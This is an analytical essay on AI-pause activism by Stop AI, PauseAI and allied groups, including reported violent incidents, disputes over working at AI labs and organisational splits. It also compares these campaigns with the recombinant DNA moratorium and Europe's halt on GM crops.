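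Reichstadter had also gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in 2025. He wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risks and call for an end to AI development. He stopped after 30 days without a response. Two other activists, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, held a shorter hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London.

By the time she was sentenced, Kaufmyn said Stop AI was turning its attention from company executives to San Francisco's legislators, which brings it closer to PauseAI's approach.

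### Violence and the rhetoric of extinction

Kirchner's disappearance did Stop AI more damage than the trial. In November 2025 the group said he had assaulted another member, whom Goldman identifies as Matthew Hall, one of its leaders. Stop AI said it feared Kirchner would get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* adds that, in the group's account, the member he attacked had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Stop AI denounced him and warned the police and the companies.

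On 21 November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go there and "murder people". Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI, and the group says it removed him. He was still missing in April 2026, and no court has tested the allegations.

That month someone attacked Altman's home with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and addresses of other AI executives. These are accusations, not court findings. Police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house within the next two days, but they had no reported connection to Moreno-Gama.

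Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all violence. PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had never held a role, joined a campaign or attended an event, and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. Its moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. They banned him after the attack, and one moderator began deleting his messages before colleagues realised investigators might need them.

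Stop AI also condemned the attack. It said Moreno-Gama had joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he was told it would.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, argues that telling young, anxious people that extinction is imminent can radicalise some of them, although she doesn't accuse either group of advocating violence. Her worry is reasonable because someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone could see violence as self-defence. At a Stop AI press conference, the AI researcher David Krueger said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", but he was urging non-violent action.

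PauseAI replies that frightened people are more dangerous when they are alone, and that an organised movement gives them something peaceful to do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a similar argument, pointing out that climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades without much violence against oil executives. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since climate change is slower and has no equivalent of the handful of people who run the leading AI companies. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks it is wrong to blame such attacks on the mere existence of these groups, and warns that ignoring people's concerns about technology can fuel extremism.

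Moreno-Gama's case is weak evidence for either side. He spent time in both groups' forums, where moderators enforced rules against violence, but if the allegations are true, those rules did not stop him. Kirchner's case is more troubling for Stop AI, because he co-founded the group and had spent years in the movement. But two alleged offenders are too few to show whether the movement causes more violence than it prevents.

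### Working with AI companies

People in the safety movement also disagree about whether to work for the companies they fear. Many safety researchers do, often because they expect someone to build the technology regardless and want careful people involved. Much of the field's money and staff has come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good.

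Elmore spent a decade in that movement and now thinks its relationship with the industry has corrupted it. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she calls working at an AI lab "evil" and argues that meaningful technical safety research will come only after a pause, when outside regulators have real power. She believes people who try to change companies from within soon adopt the companies' assumptions. She also complains that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the small crowds as a reason to dismiss her strategy.

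When Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at a large grantmaker, joined Anthropic in November 2025, Elmore called him a sellout. Carlsmith had written that AI had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future, so he agreed with Elmore about the danger but disagreed about whether joining Anthropic would reduce it.

Several people who replied to Elmore's post thought the dispute was more ordinary than she made it sound, because reasonable people can differ over how much safety work is possible inside a lab, how well a mass movement would work, and how likely extinction is. Others objected to her tone. After she accused one critic of threatening not to care about the problem, another pointed out that he had worked with her team on the case for grassroots lobbying. But one reader thought her bluntness attracted people who were tired of effective altruism's deference to the industry.

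Elmore is right that a salary and a friendly workplace can bias someone's judgement, but this doesn't show that insiders achieve nothing. People took Jacob Coxon's warning seriously partly because he had worked at Anthropic, and company employees signed the July appeal to Washington. These examples are better evidence for speaking out or leaving than for staying and keeping quiet.

PauseAI has friendlier relations with the safety field. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, is now its largest funder, according to Goldman. After Coxon resigned, Fournes's *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* urged everyone working in AI safety to spend the next few days contacting politicians and journalists, ideally through existing organisations. Fournes has also said that some allies, including Yoshua Bengio, keep their distance to protect a middle-ground position.

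A contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* argues that the group imitates the climate movement without the scientific consensus that gave climate activists their authority. Closer contact has won over at least one sceptic, who wrote in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* that PauseAI US's strategy and messaging were more reasonable than expected.

### Why PauseAI disowned PauseAI US

By September 2026 PauseAI had formally withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. In an email to volunteers, PauseAI said that pointing out harmful actions was right, but condemned attacks on people's character as incompatible with its commitment to non-violence. It added that the movement would not win by vilifying the people it was "trying to bring to the table". PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* likewise presents an open, respectful community as a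 way to reduce the risk of violence.

Elmore has defended confrontation, arguing that people in the industry find polite criticism too easy to ignore, that an angry exchange can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that public criticism brings in donations and recruits. She has said there is "no 'right' way" to tell people that they are doing wrong. She has also suggested that AI developers could face trials like those at Nuremberg. Critics took this as a threat of retroactive punishment that would drive away safety researchers, while defenders replied that a fair trial is the lawful alternative to violence.

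PauseAI's practical case for the split is stronger than its stated principle. Harsh words about someone's character are not violence, and a campaign that says companies have broken their promises is bound to raise questions about whether their leaders can be trusted. Several people who disliked Elmore's conduct made this objection. But the shared name did cause confusion. One person said they had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed it endorsed her approach.

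Some commentators suspected that PauseAI also wanted to reassure funders whom Elmore had put off. This is plausible given PauseAI's finances that summer, but PauseAI did not give it as a reason. The split left PauseAI without an endorsed organisation in the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

### The alliance with Pull The Plug

While PauseAI was separating from a group with the same demand, its British chapter was working with Pull The Plug, which focuses on AI's present harms. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes their joint march in February as a coalition between "historically opposed" camps. Campaigners on present harms have often seen talk of extinction as a distraction that flatters the industry, while many safety researchers have feared that causes such as copyright would draw attention away from their own.

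The writer Anton Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement that tried to address everyone's concerns could end up dropping existential risk and damaging the field's reputation for expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result.

The alliance gave PauseAI UK a larger march without requiring it to change its demand. But Pull The Plug has no obvious reason to want its supporters to move on to worrying about extinction, as PauseAI hopes they will. The two groups can cooperate easily while both ask for more democratic control of AI. Cooperating would be harder if a government offered protections for workers and artists but let the training of more powerful models continue.

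## What did campaigns against recombinant DNA and GM crops achieve?

PauseAI wants governments to hold back a technology before it causes the disaster people fear. Governments have done this before with genetic engineering, at least for a while. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA breeders have altered with such techniques, usually to help them survive weedkiller or resist insects.

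### Scientists suspend their own experiments

By 1974 biologists could put foreign DNA into bacteria and let the bacteria copy it. They usually worked with *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain could escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. That July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

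Paul Berg and his ten co-signatories admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". They wanted the suspension to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international conference early the next year.

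Many scientists objected to the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Compliance was easier because the request was narrow, hardly any company yet had money at stake, and the signatories were the people best placed to do the research. Two of them, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed the basic technique.

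In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the moratorium with containment rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The scientists agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines, which set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. The guidelines bound only researchers funded by the NIH.

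The scientists' moratorium lasted seven months. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. By then, tests had shown that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut, and the feared epidemics had not occurred.

### Citizens decide in Cambridge

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA on the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the riskier work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted a two-year moratorium, according to *The late Cambridge Mayor Alfred Vellucci welcomed Life Sciences Labs to Cambridge* (Lev-Ari, 2016). After a second hearing in July, the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at levels P3 and P4, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. Less risky work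 could continue.

The council also asked a board of ordinary residents, including a nun and a nurse, to study the question. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The board concluded that the research could go ahead under extra safeguards, and the council unanimously agreed in February 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* noted that even Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for the ordinance.

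Cambridge's recombinant DNA ordinance applied the NIH guidelines to every laboratory in the city, including private ones that federal rules did not cover. The city also set up a committee to oversee the work and required each institution to write a safety manual. The committee still exists under a new name, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance Cambridge MA* (2022).

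Gizmodo Australia reports that the controversy led Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist who went on to develop important methods for isolating genes, to move his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York. Proposals for a federal law failed. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The 1976 debate may have helped, because firms may have liked knowing exactly which rules they had to follow. But Cambridge Day probably gives the debate too much credit in saying it led to the boom, since Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway.

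Residents of Cambridge won a lasting say over recombinant DNA research, though not the ban their mayor wanted. A group of them spent months studying the technology, which frightened many of their neighbours, and then let the research continue. Pull The Plug demands citizens' assemblies, but an assembly on AI might also let development continue.

### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

European activists had questioned genetic engineering since the 1980s, but most of the public knew little about it. This changed in 1996, when the first American GM crops reached Europe and the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Early the next year, scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Newspapers became much more hostile to GM food, although neither the disease nor the sheep had anything to do with it. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose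 from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain, according to Charlie Harrison's *Go Mobilize* (2023), an essay on what AI protesters can learn from the episode. Harrison surveyed six historians for the essay and has taken part in AI protests.

Supermarkets were vulnerable to the campaign because GM ingredients made food only slightly cheaper, so shoppers lost little by refusing them. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets and worked with the press, and in March 1998 the British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients. Other large European retailers had followed by the spring of 1999. Harrison warns against overstating the supermarkets' role, because several governments, some of which included Green parties, had already begun banning EU-approved crops in 1997.

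EU procedure helped opponents of GM crops. Companies needed approval to sell a GM crop, and approval normally required the support of a large majority of national governments, so a minority could delay it. Approvals stopped after October 1998. In June 1999, five governments said they would block new ones until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The European Commission could have tried to force approvals through but mostly waited.

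Activists also destroyed field trials, often in secret, and guarding one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The number of trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Sabotage probably explains only part of the fall, since companies had little reason to test crops they could not sell. Activists did not need very large crowds, as Harrison found no GM protests in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people.

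The halt ended in 2004, after new labelling and tracing laws took effect and the Commission approved Bt-11 sweetcorn, according to IISD, a sustainable development research institute. The approval covered imports, not planting.

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU denied that a moratorium existed, but in 2006 a WTO panel found that one had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was established. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US trade office's record of the case, identifies the breach as "undue delay". The panel rejected the other complaints against the moratorium but ruled against the national bans, because governments had not based them on adequate risk assessments.

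The ruling had little effect on what European farmers grew. The complainants had not challenged the EU's approval system itself, according to Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs* (2006), so the EU could keep strict rules if it applied them without undue delay. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in 2008 but soon agreed to suspend the request.

In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of approved GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. Nineteen countries did so for all or part of their territory. By 2018, European farmers were growing GM crops on around 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. But a commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, another of Harrison's essays, points out that the EU still imports many GM products. Much of this is soya for animal feed.

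The EU is loosening its rules for newer methods such as gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. The European Commission says the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as conventional once officials verify them. Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026) explains that plants with more complex changes will still need authorisation, and that countries may still ban growing them. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, complains that the law deregulates the great majority of the "new GMOs". Older kinds of GM crop remain under the strict rules.

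### The Greenpeace acquittal

In July 1999, 28 Greenpeace activists cut down part of a trial of GM maize on a farm in Norfolk, England, and sealed it in bags. A jury acquitted them of theft but couldn't agree on the charge of criminal damage, and a second jury acquitted them of that in September 2000. The jurors accepted that the activists had a "lawful excuse", according to The Independent's *Greenpeace GM crop attack declared legal*. Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person may damage property to protect other property, and Greenpeace argued that pollen from the maize would contaminate nearby crops.

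Stop AI's necessity defence, which Wynd Kaufmyn planned to use at her trial in San Francisco, is harder to establish than the English defence of lawful excuse. Lawful excuse depends largely on what the defendants honestly believed, even if they were wrong, while California's necessity test also depends on what a reasonable person would have thought. The Greenpeace activists could also point to a specific field that was about to release pollen, a far more immediate threat than the one Stop AI described. Lawful excuse would not have helped Kaufmyn even in England, because it is a defence to damaging property and she was convicted of other offences.

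The acquittal did not legalise crop destruction. An agricultural lawyer explained in FWi's *GM acquittal sets no precedent* (2000) that another jury could decide a similar case differently, and the British government said its GM crop trials would continue. The farmer, William Brigham, called the activists bullies and said the raid had frightened his family. McHughen (2000), in *Fighting a lost cause*, argued that the victory meant little because campaigners had already lost the fight against GM crops. That was true in most of the world's big farming countries, but not in Europe.

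### Did the halt do more harm than good?

Whether the halt was a success depends on whether GM crops were dangerous, and the evidence suggests they weren't. A 2016 US National Academies review found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were less safe to eat than conventional ones. Mark Lynas, who helped start the British campaign, apologised for it at Oxford in January 2013. *‘I was wrong’* (2013), on the Genetic Literacy Project's pro-GM website, describes him admitting to factual errors and to putting passionate advocacy before science. Harrison agrees that Europe regulated GM crops too heavily.

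European farmers lost access to crops that need less insecticide, and European science lost investment. The German chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States in 2012, citing a lack of acceptance of the technology in Europe.

The harm may have been worse in poor countries. According to the UN trade body UNCTAD, the United States told the World Trade Organization that Europe's moratorium had led some developing countries to restrict GM trade and hold back research. The United States had an interest in selling the crops, but the effect it described is plausible. Zambia refused American GM maize during a food shortage in 2002, partly out of concern for its exports to Europe. Its government also cited health risks, and it is unclear what it would have done without the European example.

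The European campaign against GM crops achieved most of what it set out to do, against an industry that spent heavily on lobbying. Europeans gained labels that let them avoid GM food, and governments gained the right to refuse GM crops for reasons other than safety. People who object to a few companies controlling the seed supply, or who don't want GM farming in their country, can reasonably count this as a democratic success.

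The GM case is therefore good evidence that activists can stop a profitable technology, but the comparison is awkward for a movement that wants people to take its scientific claims seriously. Harrison replies that many AI researchers are themselves worried and some of them protest, whereas environmentalists and farmers led the GM campaign. That makes the AI campaign more like the recombinant DNA debate, which scientists started, although the worst fears in that debate also turned out to be wrong.

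### How well do these cases fit AI?

| | Recombinant DNA: scientists | Recombinant DNA: Cambridge | GM crops in Europe | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for a halt | Berg and ten colleagues | The mayor, with support from residents and some scientists | Campaign groups, then national governments | Signatories of the 2023 open letter, PauseAI, Stop AI |
| What it covered | Two types of experiment | P3 and P4 experiments | New EU approvals; some countries also banned approved crops | Training more powerful general-purpose models; Stop AI would ban all such models |
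| Where pressure could be applied | Scientists' reputations, public funding | City council | Supermarkets, field trials, national governments | Governments, company reputations, perhaps chip suppliers |
| How far it reached | Worldwide | One city | The EU; planting continued elsewhere | No pause yet; it would need at least the United States and China |
| How long it lasted | Seven months | Three months, then three more | About five and a half years, with little planting since | PauseAI: until AI is safe and under democratic control; Stop AI: permanently |
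| What ended it | Containment rules | City ordinance with extra safeguards | Labelling and tracing rules, then a new approval | – |

GM campaigners had an advantage that AI campaigners lack, because a GM crop was illegal to sell until governments approved it. When governments disagreed, the crop stayed off the market, as the campaigners wanted. An AI company generally needs no permission to train a model, so training continues when governments disagree. The licensing agency in PauseAI's proposed treaty would reverse this, but governments would first have to agree to the treaty.

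A partial victory was also worth more to GM campaigners than it would be to PauseAI. Campaigners who kept GM crops out of their own country's fields had most of what they wanted, even if American farmers planted them. If superintelligence is as dangerous as PauseAI believes, a country that stops training it gains little protection from one that continues. Local rules can also move the work elsewhere, as they did with Maniatis's laboratory. Harrison thinks the same could happen if California restricted training, since companies could move their headquarters to Texas.

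Harrison therefore uses the GM case mainly to ask whether protests could lead the United States to impose a pause on its own, which it might be able to do temporarily through its control over advanced chips. Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) estimates that protests raised the probability of Europe's GM moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. Its estimates for international agreements are much lower. Harrison estimates that the American campaign for a nuclear freeze added 5 to 15 points to the chance of the arms treaties that followed, and that protests against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, added 1 to 10 points to the chance of stricter global rules.

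These numbers are personal judgements, mostly made after a few hours of reading about each case. Harrison picked cases in which protest might have mattered, so the numbers aren't evidence of how often protest fails. But their order is believable, since protesters have more influence over their own government than over an agreement between several governments.

Consumer pressure is unlikely to work as well on AI as it did on GM crops. Harrison gives three reasons: companies were not building models for short-term profit, AI is spread across too many products to boycott, and many people use it for free. The first reason is weaker now that AI companies depend more on paying customers. But those customers get far more from AI than shoppers got from GM ingredients. Keeping existing models available would make a pause easier to accept, as Harrison argues, but wouldn't give anyone a reason to boycott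 them.

Other parts of the 2023 comparison are now out of date. Harrison thought the biotechnology industry had lobbied harder than AI companies had, spending over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003, but warned that this could change quickly. It has since changed, with a single political fund backed by AI investors, Leading the Future, launching in 2025 with more than $100 million. Harrison also considered the lack of political allies the main obstacle to a pause. PauseAI's cause has since gained some allies, including the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill, but GM campaigners had allies inside governments that could block approvals.

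Harrison advises talking less about the probability of extinction and more about injustice, with named companies as the villains. GM campaigners used slogans such as "Monsatan", aimed at the seed company Monsanto. They had no friends inside Monsanto to lose, as Harrison acknowledges, whereas the AI safety movement has many inside AI companies. PauseAI's break with PauseAI US over personal attacks suggests that PauseAI would find the advice hard to follow.

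The recombinant DNA moratorium looks closer to what the 2023 open letter asked for, a short voluntary halt at the request of experts. But Berg's group included the people who would otherwise have run the experiments, while no leading AI lab accepted the letter's request. Biologists could also check whether they had been too cautious by testing weakened bacteria in secure laboratories, and relax the rules as results came in. AI researchers can test the models they have, but nobody has found a safe experiment that would show how a superintelligent one would behave.
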